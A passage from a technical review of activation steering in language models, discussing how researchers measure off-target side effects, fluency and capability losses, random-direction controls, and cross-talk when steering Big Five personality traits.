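Siu and colleagues divide the target effect by the headroom because a gain is harder to achieve when the score is already high. They leave entanglement in raw units because dividing would make trivial changes look very large. A rise of one percentage point from a baseline of 99% would count as much as a rise from zero to 100%. Both choices are reasonable, but they make the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, which the benchmark also reports, harder to interpret. If the target and one other score both rise from 0.90 to 0.92, and nothing else is tested, this ratio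 is 0.2 / 0.02 = 10, while the specificity ratio is 1.

In the benchmark, the effectiveness of steering against bias stayed below 20%, which Siu and colleagues attribute partly to high baseline scores. Yet one method achieved ratios of 7.05 and 8.37 on bias in two of the models, while the best ratio for hallucination was 1.76. A high ratio can therefore accompany a small effect on a target score that had little room to rise.

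The benchmark covers five steering methods, three main models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and 18 datasets. It groups the datasets into nine perspectives: refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, hallucination that contradicts a supplied text, hallucination that invents unsupported facts, social behaviour, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement. Social behaviour includes sycophancy, claiming human qualities, favouring a brand and trying to keep the user talking. Normative judgement combines commonsense morality with political views.

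DIM, ACE and CAA each build a direction from a difference of means. DIM removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction, while ACE resets that part to its average level in the contrasting examples. CAA computes the difference from multiple-choice questions and adds the direction at the tokens after the instruction. PCA uses the direction along which the activations vary most. LAT does the same with differences between randomly paired activations and steers at several layers at once.

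For each combination, the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best on a validation set. They rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. This filter removes some spillover before the benchmark measures it. Without the filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered against hallucination.

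Their main steering targets were refusal, hallucination and bias. These aren't personality traits, but each intervention has a label and a list of things it shouldn't change. The values below show entanglement for two of the targets, in percentage points, averaged over models and methods. The harmful share is the part of the squared change that made a score worse.

| Outcome | Steering against hallucination | Harmful share | Steering against bias | Harmful share |
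|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative judgement (morality only) | 6.9 | 90% | 3.4 | 93% |
| Social behaviour | 4.2 | 62% | 3.7 | 67% |
| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 | 61% | 3.1 | 76% |
| Bias | 2.9 | 83% | – | – |
| Hallucination | – | – | 2.2 | 52% |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% | 0.8 | 85% |

Across the whole benchmark, social behaviour was the most vulnerable, with scores falling by as much as 76%, while entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2% for every target. Steering against refusal had the most widespread side effects and accounts for much of the overall ranking.

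The harmful shares add information that the main measure, entanglement, leaves out. When the researchers steered against bias, the change in hallucination was split almost evenly between improvement and deterioration, which an entanglement of 2.2 does not show. Of 990 off-target changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared change, so they were larger as well as more numerous. But a change can be given a sign in ways other than whether it is harmful. To judge whether a trait is mixed, researchers would want to know whether an outcome moved in the direction a second factor predicts, and that might be an improvement.

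Steering against hallucination made Gemma more politically left-leaning and Llama more right-leaning, with the largest shifts 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Averaging those two signed shifts would give 1.5% to the left, which describes neither. If a political outlook were part of what "freedom from hallucination" means, both models should have shifted in the same direction. The opposite shifts fit better with something specific to each model or to the vectors made from it. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the simplest explanation, but treat it as a hypothesis that their experiments can't test.

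These political results also depended on how the researchers scored answers. At first they looked for a valid choice in the model's text, but across the steered runs, 66.7% of Llama's answers and 35.1% of Gemma's contained none, compared with 0.1% of Qwen's. Since the score was the percentage of left-leaning choices, failures to answer could have looked like a shift to the right. The researchers therefore based the published shifts on the probabilities the model gave to the two choices, which show which one it favoured even when its text contained no valid choice.

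The figures for social behaviour are less certain than those for reasoning. A judge model scored each behaviour on about 110 prompts, and in earlier work its average agreement with human raters was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers advise reading these results as trends. Entanglement is also a root mean square, so random error can look like spillover. If a score doesn't really change but comes out 0.03 too high in one run and 0.03 too low in another, the signed mean is zero but the root mean square is 0.03.

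When the researchers steered Llama away from inventing facts, PCA also made it contradict a supplied text less often, whereas CAA made it do so more often. Spillover whose direction depends on the steering method is hard to attribute to the meaning of the label. In a separate experiment, the researchers steered toward commonsense morality, which is closer to a trait. In Llama, this raised the morality score by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods also made the model more biased, both explicitly and implicitly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if morality includes fairness.

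### General, control and robust specificity

A list of outcomes is more informative if researchers have a reason to expect each one to stay the same. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, sort outcomes by how closely they relate to the target. A direction has general specificity if the model stays fluent and keeps its abilities on unrelated tasks. It has control specificity if closely related behaviour stays the same. It has robust specificity if that related behaviour also stays the same under unusual or adversarial inputs.

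Goyal and Daumé's hallucination experiment illustrates all three kinds of specificity. They tried to make a model follow a passage in its prompt when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. For general specificity, they measured fluency, knowledge and school mathematics. For control specificity, they asked questions without any passage and checked whether the model could still answer from memory. For robust specificity, they added a distracting passage and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

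Steering made the models more faithful to the passages and largely preserved their fluency, test scores and answers from memory. But it also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant passages. The experiments on refusal followed the same pattern.

The label "faithful to context" was therefore too generous. A model that relies more on any text in its prompt will do better when the text is relevant and worse when it isn't. This one broader disposition can explain both results, so the spillover suggests that the trait was misnamed more than that two traits were mixed together. The tests of fluency and memory couldn't have revealed the problem, because neither included a passage the model should ignore.

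General specificity mainly helps to rule out damage. Control specificity is closer to discriminant validity, because it is a measure of whether the intervention can change one behaviour without changing the most similar one. Studies rarely test it. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight included some check of general specificity, two checked control specificity and none tested robust specificity.

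Their own results for control specificity may also be somewhat inflated. They chose the steering strength on validation data by balancing the target behaviour against the control behaviour, and in most of their reported experiments they also used control examples to build the direction. A good result on similar control questions therefore partly reflects that selection. They didn't use the distracting passages in the selection, so those passages are a more independent test.

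### What an average can hide

Averages can hide side effects even when a study tests the right behaviour. In Anthropic's experiment, a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, but the scores for age and disability bias fell by 17% and 7%. Someone who saw only the overall score would miss the large effect on age bias.

Raedler, Li and colleagues, in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained models and in models with further fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores did not show this difference.

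For example, suppose that 40% of a model's answers are stereotyped, 40% go against the stereotype and 20% are irrelevant. Steering eliminates the irrelevant answers, leaving 45% stereotyped and 55% against the stereotype. A score that ignores irrelevant answers improves from 50% stereotyped to 45%, even though the model now gives more stereotyped answers.

Averages over prompts have a similar weakness. If steering raises a score by 2 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average effect is 0.8, the same as if it raised the score by 0.8 on every prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the share of prompts on which the score moves the wrong way alongside the average. That share also helps in judging purity, since steering with a label that covers two dispositions might have opposite effects on prompts that bring out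 different ones.

Combining side effects into one score also means deciding how much each should count. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) gives each steering method a composite score for side effects, but the methods rank differently on the individual measures. A method can get the best composite score because it has the fewest side effects or because its worst ones carry little weight.

### What a report needs before it bears on purity

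A reader can calculate any of these summaries from the full signed matrix, but can't recover the matrix from the summaries. For example, Anthropic's anti-abortion feature has a specificity ratio of 50 / 21.6, or 2.3, if immigration is the only other outcome. Its row looks fairly specific, and only the immigration column shows that it affected the immigration outcome more than the feature labelled with immigration did. If several labels name overlapping mixtures, the evidence will be a pattern across rows and columns, which a single ratio can't preserve.

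*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method researchers can use to find side effects outside the chosen columns. The method compares what a model writes with and without an intervention, in response to the same prompts, and looks for systematic differences. Testing so many possible differences will turn up some by chance, so the method limits the expected proportion of false discoveries. The differences it finds can suggest new columns for the matrix, which researchers can then test on fresh prompts.

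Studies should compare the side effects of two steering directions at strengths that change the target trait equally. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that side effects generally grow as the effect on the target grows. Suppose one optimism direction raises optimism by 0.8 and leniency by 0.4, while a rebuilt one raises them by 0.4 and 0.2. The rebuilt direction may be the same direction at half the strength, so its smaller effect on leniency doesn't show that rebuilding reduced spillover. Researchers should increase its strength until it also raises optimism by 0.8 before comparing leniency. Dividing each direction's effect on leniency by its effect on optimism gives an equivalent comparison only if the two effects grow in proportion.

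The choice of comparison vector also affects how specific an effect looks. A random vector doesn't reproduce the effects of having built a vector from instructions, so *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses a vector for a rival target, built from the same data by the same recipe. Suppose the vector for one ethical framework raises that framework's score by 0.50, and the rival's vector raises the same score by 0.45. The whole 0.50 would look specific to the framework if the comparison were a random vector that changed nothing, but only 0.05 would if the comparison were the rival's vector.

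Random vectors are still useful for estimating general disturbance. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports how far steering shifted a small model's output probabilities at five strengths, alongside the shift from a matched random direction. The shift rose from 0.019 to 0.303 for the steering direction and from 0.011 to 0.181 for the random one. At every strength, the random direction caused more than half as much shift as the steering direction. Without this comparison, readers might attribute the entire steering shift to the trait named by the label.

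Studies need to test several strengths because effects may not grow steadily. When Yap steered toward eagerness to use tools, the average number of tool calls other than requests for help was 0.30 without steering, and 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00 at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Cohen's d for the same change was 0.32, 0.63 and 0.39. It fell at strength 3 because d divides by the spread, and the runs had become much more varied. The choice of unit therefore affects whether the strongest steering appears to have the largest target effect, and it also affects a specificity ratio calculated at one strength.

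Reversing the steering direction can also show whether off-target effects depend on that direction. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, but steering the opposite way removed these gains or turned them into losses. If any small disturbance could cause these gains, both directions should have produced similar ones.

Studies can also underestimate spillover when scores reach the top or bottom of their scale. The left-wing feature in Anthropic's study reduced anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero, so the test could not have shown a stronger effect. All nine agentic traits that Zeng and colleagues tested, including "autonomous" and "curious", already scored high in both models without steering. The strongest steering raised them by an average of only 3.78 points out of 100 in one model and 2.42 in the other, compared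 with 21.36 and 11.30 for general personality and style traits.

A ceiling distorts the off-target columns by hiding increases while leaving decreases visible. If "curious" starts near 100, a study could find that some directions reduce curiosity and none increase it, however the model stores the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) converts scores to a logit scale, which gives more weight to small changes near the ends but can't restore differences that the judge never recorded. A harder test is a better remedy. "Autonomous" was near its ceiling on Zeng and colleagues' scale, whereas Yap's unsteered model, a different one facing different tasks, directed 78% of its tool calls to asking the user for help.

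The prompts must also give each behaviour a chance to appear. Ong and colleagues used separate sets of prompts for behaviours that arise only in certain situations. For example, a model can't show how it handles being corrected if nobody corrects it. Without such prompts, a zero in the matrix could mean either that steering had no effect or that the test couldn't have detected one.

Finally, outcomes should not share a scoring rule. Yap scores a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user for help and as deferential if it asks at least once, so any change in autonomy produces an equal and opposite change in deference. The autonomy direction changed the two scores by 0.94 and −0.94. The specificity ratio for these two labels can never exceed 1, no matter how precise the direction is, because the largest off-target effect is always at least as big as the target effect.

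The same rule affects autonomy scores at high strengths. At a strength of 5, the autonomy direction stopped the model from using any tools. The model never asked for help, so every run counted as perfectly autonomous.

Yap acknowledges the overlap and notes that the scores for tool use and risk come from separate counts. But both counts are taken from the same runs, which last at most five turns, so a model that stops asking questions has more turns left for searching and running code. The risk score is also a fraction of all tool calls, including requests for help, so it can rise just because the model asks less often. Measuring risk on tasks where the model can't ask for help would remove both connections.

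## What do losses of fluency, ability and relevance say about the trait?

Steering often makes a model write worse as well as differently. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including the Big Five traits, deception, talking like a pirate, writing in capitals and impersonating Marie Curie. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 when they prompted Llama to behave in these ways and 82.4 when they prompted a stronger OpenAI model. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 with prompting.

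Steering and prompting were about equally effective for the personality traits, with average trait scores of 90.8 for steered Llama and 87.9 for prompted Llama. The coherence and relevance figures cover all 50 behaviours, so they don't show how coherent or relevant the personality answers were. But if a model can act out a trait on request and still make sense, incoherence is probably not part of what the trait's label means.

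Steered models may lose some relevance because they show too much of the target behaviour. Bas and Novak found that steered models often abandoned the question and turned entirely to the behaviour. For example, a model steered toward veganism might answer a question about taxes by talking about farm animals. They also saw repetition and non sequiturs, which are harder to explain this way.

Steering can also lower test scores. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to a handful of sparse-autoencoder features. They tried 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions and compared the results with putting the same request in the prompt:

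| | Llama 8B, prompted | Llama 8B, steered | Llama 70B, prompted | Llama 70B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested behaviour (1–5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 46% | 87% | 73% |

Without any request, the two models scored 64% and 86%, so prompting cost them nothing.

The loss varied greatly between behaviours. Steering the smaller model to be diplomatic left its accuracy at 60.8%, while humour reduced it to 32.2% and being "educational and accessible" to 24.7%. That last score doesn't show that ignorance is part of what "educational" names. One likely reason for the difference is how far each request had to move the model, since answers to exam questions are already fairly diplomatic, whereas humour was almost absent before steering. Sprejer and colleagues attribute the loss to the steering mechanism rather than the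 behaviours. Some of the lost accuracy may also not reflect lost knowledge, because they counted an answer as wrong if the model rambled and never marked its final choice.

Anthropic's researchers found a similar loss of ability with persona vectors. They fine-tuned models on data that gave them bad traits, and subtracting the matching vectors while the models wrote suppressed the traits but lowered MMLU scores. When they instead added the same kind of vector during fine-tuning, so that the training would shift the model less toward the trait, MMLU scores barely changed. The labels were the same in both experiments, so the loss depended on how the researchers used the vectors.

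### Damage grows with strength

General damage is weak evidence about what a trait label names, because it increases with steering strength and steering in almost any direction can cause it. Plotting scores against strength tests whether the damage increases with strength. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range, approaching zero at the highest strengths.

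Incoherence kept growing after the trait had begun to fade, which suggests that it isn't part of the trait. If it were, it should be greatest where the trait is strongest. The damage to the text probably caused the decline in the trait score, since a judge can't find much agreeableness in incoherent text. Damage can also raise a trait score, as when Yap's model stopped acting altogether and was scored as perfectly autonomous. The averages of 44.0 and 49.3 pool all of Bas and Novak's trials, so they may overstate the damage steering does at a well-chosen strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that earlier work on steering found that MMLU accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points at strengths of 1 and −1, although large strengths made the text worse.

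To compare strength curves, researchers need a common unit. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models of different sizes toward concepts such as Paris. The raw direction was between 12% and 27% as long as the activations it was added to, and this share did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The same α was therefore a different intervention in each model. They solved this by setting the push to a fixed fraction c of the length of the activations:

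h′ = h + c‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the average length of the activations at that layer and v/‖v‖ is the direction rescaled to a length of one. With c = 0.2, the push is always a fifth as long as a typical activation. On this scale too, the effect on the target rose and then fell.

The same problem arises when comparing traits. If the raw vector for "anxious" is twice as long as the one for "polite", steering with α = 1 pushes twice as hard toward anxiety, and that alone may explain a larger loss of fluency. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore rescales the directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, to the same length within each layer.

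Raj then looked for the strength that changed each behaviour most without lowering accuracy by more than a set amount on three tests of knowledge and common sense. With a limit of three percentage points, 55 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had a usable strength. On new questions, 40 of the 55 still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit.

Although these strengths protected three tests, accuracy on school mathematics problems still fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. This estimate is rough, because Raj used only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text from Wikipedia. The size of this loss could be predicted well from the length of the push relative to the activations (rank correlation 0.819), even without knowing the trait label.

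### Random directions of equal length

A strength curve alone can't show whether these losses come from the trait, because a second factor mixed into the steering direction also has more effect as strength increases. Researchers therefore also steer along random directions of the same length.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) provides a simple example. A direction for explaining things by analogy raised a model's overall score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of identical length left it at 3.22. Raj made the comparison more demanding by using three kinds of control vector:

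- random vectors of the same length as the real one
- vectors built from the same examples by the same recipe, but with the "more" and "less" labels swapped in a random half of the pairs
- random vectors scaled until they changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did

The real directions raised the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while all three controls barely raised it. The result for the third control is the most informative, since it means disturbing the model to the same degree doesn't produce the behaviour.

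These comparisons show that random disturbance didn't cause the target effect, sycophancy, but they leave open whether it caused the loss of mathematical ability. To find out, researchers have to give the randomly steered models the same ability tests. If a trait direction lowers accuracy by 12 points and random directions of equal length lower it by 10, the trait can explain little of the loss. If random directions lower it by only 1 point, the other 11 points need another explanation, which may not be the trait.

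*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) does report ability scores for random directions. The method adjusts the steering strength to the context, and the researchers steered toward one task and measured accuracy on eleven. Random directions lowered average accuracy by about 11 to 33 percentage points. The loss of about 20 points that Sprejer and colleagues found in the smaller Llama model is within that range. The methods are too different for a direct comparison, but a direction doesn't have to represent anything to cause a loss of this size.

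Steering along random directions sometimes had a target effect too. When the prompts left out the task instructions, steering with adjustable strength raised MMLU accuracy by 55.5 points along random directions, compared with 57.0 points along directions built for the purpose. A random vector is therefore not always an inactive control, especially if its strength has been tuned to the task.

### Producing the same trait with less damage

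Another way to test whether a loss belongs to the trait is to produce the trait by a different route. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering at the Source* with attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Their two main models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, have about thirty heads in each layer.

They used six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning chronically helpless. At one particular attention layer in each model, the persona's direction in the residual stream changed abruptly. They then scored each head in that layer by how much it contributed to the persona vector in the layer's output. The same three heads scored highest for all six personas. When they switched off these and other high-scoring heads, Qwen largely stopped showing the persona specified in its system prompt,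 while its coherence and MMLU scores held steady.

The researchers then compared steering through the three heads with steering the whole residual stream. For each method, they calculated the average trait score it could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, this was 17.8 for steering the residual stream at its usual place, after the layer's final step, and 60.7 for steering the heads. They repeated the comparison for raising and lowering each persona, a total of 12 cases per model. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 cases for Qwen and 9 for Llama.

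The model, the label, the contrasting prompts and the judge were the same in each comparison. If incoherence were part of being humorous, any intervention that produces the same humour score should reduce coherence by about the same amount. The narrower intervention reduced it much less, so most of the original loss came from the steering method. Izawa and colleagues suggest that vectors taken from the residual stream carry a lot of unrelated information, which steering then amplifies. They also computed a separate vector for each head, so the improvement may be due to cleaner vectors as well as to the smaller site, both of which are features of the method.

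The exceptions were all harmful personas. When the researchers made Llama more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate, steering the residual stream just after the attention layer worked better than steering the heads. For these personas, steering the heads also sometimes caused larger drops on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Izawa and colleagues think that harmful behaviour may rely on some of the same circuits as factual reasoning. If so, part of the loss would be more closely connected to the trait.

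Changing how many layers researchers steer can have a similar effect. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward emotions. When they added vectors at every layer, 69.9% of the open-ended answers expressed the intended emotion, but fluency averaged only 1.6 out of 5. When they added vectors built in the same way at just two middle layers, 74.5% expressed it and fluency averaged 4.3. Steering two layers produced the emotion at least as often, so the emotion didn't cause the nearly unreadable text.

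A stable MMLU score doesn't rule out general damage. In the study by Izawa and colleagues, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that ruined the models' writing. Sprejer and colleagues found large losses on MMLU, perhaps because they asked the models to write out their reasoning first, and incoherent reasoning can spoil the answer.

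The damage that accompanies the target effect also depends on the prompt's language. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 methods and reports that the target effect often persists when prompts are in languages other than English, but fluency and relevance decline further. No activation-steering method achieved a stronger target effect than a good prompt without causing more side effects overall.

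### When fluency stays stable

Some studies report little or no damage. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered five models up and down on each of the Big Five traits and concluded that fluency remained stable. But they had chosen the highest steering strength that kept average fluency at 3.5 or above out of 5, which partly explains the result.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a similar filter. They regard a collapse in text quality as a failure of the method, so they further analysed only the methods whose fluency averaged at least 4 out of 5. They also point out that people speak less fluently when they are emotional. A strict filter might therefore remove a real consequence of the state the researchers are trying to produce.

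Fluency still varied within the limits that Bhandari and colleagues set. These are the changes from the unsteered scores for Llama-3-8B, with both scores on scales from 1 to 5:

| Trait | Steered up: trait | Steered up: fluency | Steered down: trait | Steered down: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.7 | +0.1 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Extraversion | +1.8 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
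| Agreeableness | +0.3 | 0.0 | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| Neuroticism | +2.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.7 |

In every row, fluency fell more at the end of the trait that people tend to like less. Lowering conscientiousness and raising neuroticism also reduced fluency in all four other models. One possible explanation is that careless and anxious characters write badly, so that poor fluency is part of the trait or follows from it.

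But for every trait except extraversion, steering toward the less likeable end also took the model further from its usual behaviour. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed sooner when they pushed models toward unusual personas than when they pushed them back toward neutral behaviour. The judge may also have scored prose lower when the character was unpleasant. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare the two ends of a trait at strengths that change the trait score by the same amount, and have fluency scored by a judge that doesn't see the trait rubric.

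Bhandari and colleagues also found only small changes in ability. Llama's MMLU accuracy changed by between −2.21 and +0.45 percentage points, and its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, by between −6 and +2. Steering openness in either direction lowered the ARC score. They ran these tests at a steering strength of 4, the lowest in their experiments, which went up to 12.

### Ability changes that differ by trait

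Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger differences between traits in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They identified individual neurons that are active more often in text high in a trait than in text low in it, and neurons with the opposite pattern. They then steered by amplifying one set and suppressing the other, rather than by adding a vector. They steered each of the Big Five up and down in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, and gave the models six tests covering instruction following, expert knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

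To compare traits, Chen and colleagues took a model's accuracy when it was high in a trait and subtracted its accuracy when it was low. The table gives the average absolute gap, the average signed gap, and the share of cases in which the gap had the same sign as the signed average.

| Trait | Average size of gap (points) | Average signed gap (points) | Cases with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
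| Openness | 11.96 | +11.17 | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | 11.70 | +10.42 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | 8.06 | +6.50 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 6.31 | +5.82 | 88.1% |
| Neuroticism | 4.00 | −1.86 | 57.1% |

Openness and extraversion had the largest effects, and models did better when they were high in either. Neuroticism had the smallest and least stable effect, and its sign was only slightly more consistent than chance.

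The comparison with unsteered models supports a trait explanation less. All ten kinds of steering raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points on average in the four similar-sized models, and lowered scores on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. Since steering toward either high or low extraversion improved instruction following, the improvement must come from something common to all the interventions, not from extraversion.

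Subtracting low from high removes this common effect if it is equally large at both ends. Let g be the effect of disturbing the model at all, and let h and l be the further effects of making it high or low in the trait:

accuracy when high = unsteered accuracy + g + h
accuracy when low = unsteered accuracy + g + l
gap = h − l

But if disturbing the model lowers the score by 5 points at the high end and 15 at the low end, a gap of 10 points appears even when h and l are both zero. This could easily happen, because each condition changes a different set of neurons. Steering toward low extraversion reduced average BBH accuracy by 39.5 points, from about 62% to about 22%, which looks more like general damage to the model than an effect of introversion. Chen and colleagues compared the steered models with unsteered ones, not with models in which they had changed the same number of randomly chosen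 neurons.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning and mathematics also depended on model size, peaking at 7 billion parameters and shrinking to near noise at 14 billion. If poor reasoning were part of a trait, it should occur in every model that shows the trait. Its near absence in the larger model therefore suggests that it isn't part of the trait, provided that model took on the trait as strongly as the smaller ones.

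### Contamination or part of the construct?

Lost ability can sometimes be part of a trait, as it is with hallucination. A model that makes things up will get more factual questions wrong, so the exceptional fall in its MMLU scores is close to what the label means. Some loss of coherence was also inevitable, because Izawa and colleagues' judge counted the absence of hallucinations toward coherence. The same losses would be surprising in a model steered toward humour.

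Openness is less clear. People who are more open also tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and Chen and colleagues put the correlation at about .35. Personality theories link openness to exploring ideas, and anxiety theories predict that worry uses up attention and so impairs thinking. Chen and colleagues turned such findings into predictions, and the models matched the predicted direction in 14 of 19 comparisons.

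Coin tosses would do as well only about 3% of the time, but the comparisons aren't independent. The theories predict that high openness, conscientiousness and extraversion should help performance. If suppressing the neurons for these traits simply did more damage than amplifying them, all three predictions would come true whether or not the theories were right. Agreeableness and neuroticism are therefore better tests. The theories predict no overall advantage for agreeable models, but they had a larger one than conscientious models did. The theories also predict that high neuroticism should hurt performance, and it did, but the effect was weak and inconsistent. Extraversion is supposed to help mainly with social and goal-seeking tasks, which these tests mostly weren't, yet its effect was almost as large as that of openness.

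The figures for agreement with human findings are also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues report a match in 87.5% of comparisons for both openness and conscientiousness, which is at least seven out of eight for each trait. Those two traits would account for all 14 matches, but Chen and colleagues also report matches for neuroticism.

Even a secure match wouldn't show that reasoning ability is part of openness. A correlation of .35 means that one explains only about 12% of the variation in the other, so many people are open to new ideas but reason no better than average. Psychologists treat the two as related constructs. If steering toward openness improves reasoning, it might do so because a curious model tries more approaches, which would be a downstream effect. The model may also have learned from human writing that open characters tend to be clever, or the high-openness text used to find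 the neurons may have been more thoughtful than the rest. A theory that predicts better reasoning gives us a reason to expect the change, but doesn't show which of these causes is responsible.

Differences in steering's effect between tasks would be more informative than its average effect. If openness helps because it encourages exploration, it should help more with problems that have several possible approaches than with routine arithmetic of equal difficulty. If steering instead causes general damage, the losses should increase with the difficulty of the problem and the length of the answer. Researchers could also look for prompts that make a model curious but leave its reasoning unchanged. If such prompts exist, a steering direction that always changes both includes something that isn't necessary for curiosity.

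## Can one Big Five trait be steered without moving the others?

The Big Five are broad traits that psychologists use to describe how people differ. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers diligence and planning, extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers kindness and trust, and neuroticism covers anxiety and moodiness. Psychologists identified them through factor analysis, which finds groups of descriptions that tend to apply to the same people. Questionnaires measure each trait with several statements, such as "I am the life of the party" for extraversion.

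The five traits are distinct but not independent. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) describes the Big Two model, which groups them into two broader traits. Conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism form "stability", while extraversion and openness form "plasticity". People who are high in one member of a group tend to be high in the others.

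The baseline for steering should allow for some spillover between correlated traits. If two traits have a correlation of 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above the mean on the first will average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean on the second. A language model trained on human writing could learn a similar link, and this wouldn't make either label a name for a blend of the two traits. But we wouldn't expect a correlation of that size to produce side effects as large as the effect on the target trait.

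### Steering one trait and scoring all five

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) found side effects of that size in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They built a direction for each trait from texts labelled high or low in it, steered the models up and down along each direction, and asked them interview versions of a Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each of the five traits. Each effect is the score under upward steering minus the score under downward steering, so it can't exceed 4 points.

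The researchers tested six versions of the directions, from unmodified to fully orthogonal (at right angles to each other), and kept the rest of the procedure the same. These are the results for Llama at the two extremes:

| Steered trait | Unmodified: target effect | Unmodified: largest side effect | Orthogonal: target effect | Orthogonal: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
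| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

With unmodified directions, steering toward openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness. Across the five traits, the target effect and the largest side effect both averaged 3.08 points in size. Making the directions orthogonal reduced the average largest side effect only to 2.86 points.

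The full matrix for Llama's orthogonal directions shows that the side effects were widespread:

| Steered trait | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.67 | 2.78 | −3.11 | 2.44 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | 2.89 | −2.00 | −1.11 | 1.44 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | −2.50 | 3.25 | −1.63 | −1.38 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | −0.38 | −2.50 | 3.00 | 1.88 |
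| Openness | 2.70 | 1.90 | −3.00 | 3.00 | 2.90 |

Steering toward the desirable end of one trait usually moved the others toward their desirable ends too, counting low neuroticism as desirable. This was true of all 20 side effects in Ministral and 18 of 20 in Llama, where both exceptions involved conscientiousness and extraversion. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the directions move the model along a broader social axis. Similarly, Yap's five agentic directions all mainly raised autonomy.

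Ministral's neuroticism direction had little effect on neuroticism and changed extraversion more. The unmodified version changed neuroticism by 0.7 points and extraversion by −1.2, and the orthogonal version changed them by −0.13 and −1.13. In an earlier study by Bhandari and colleagues, unsteered Ministral already had the lowest possible neuroticism score, so steering down couldn't lower it further. That doesn't explain why steering up had so little effect.

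### How orthogonalisation works

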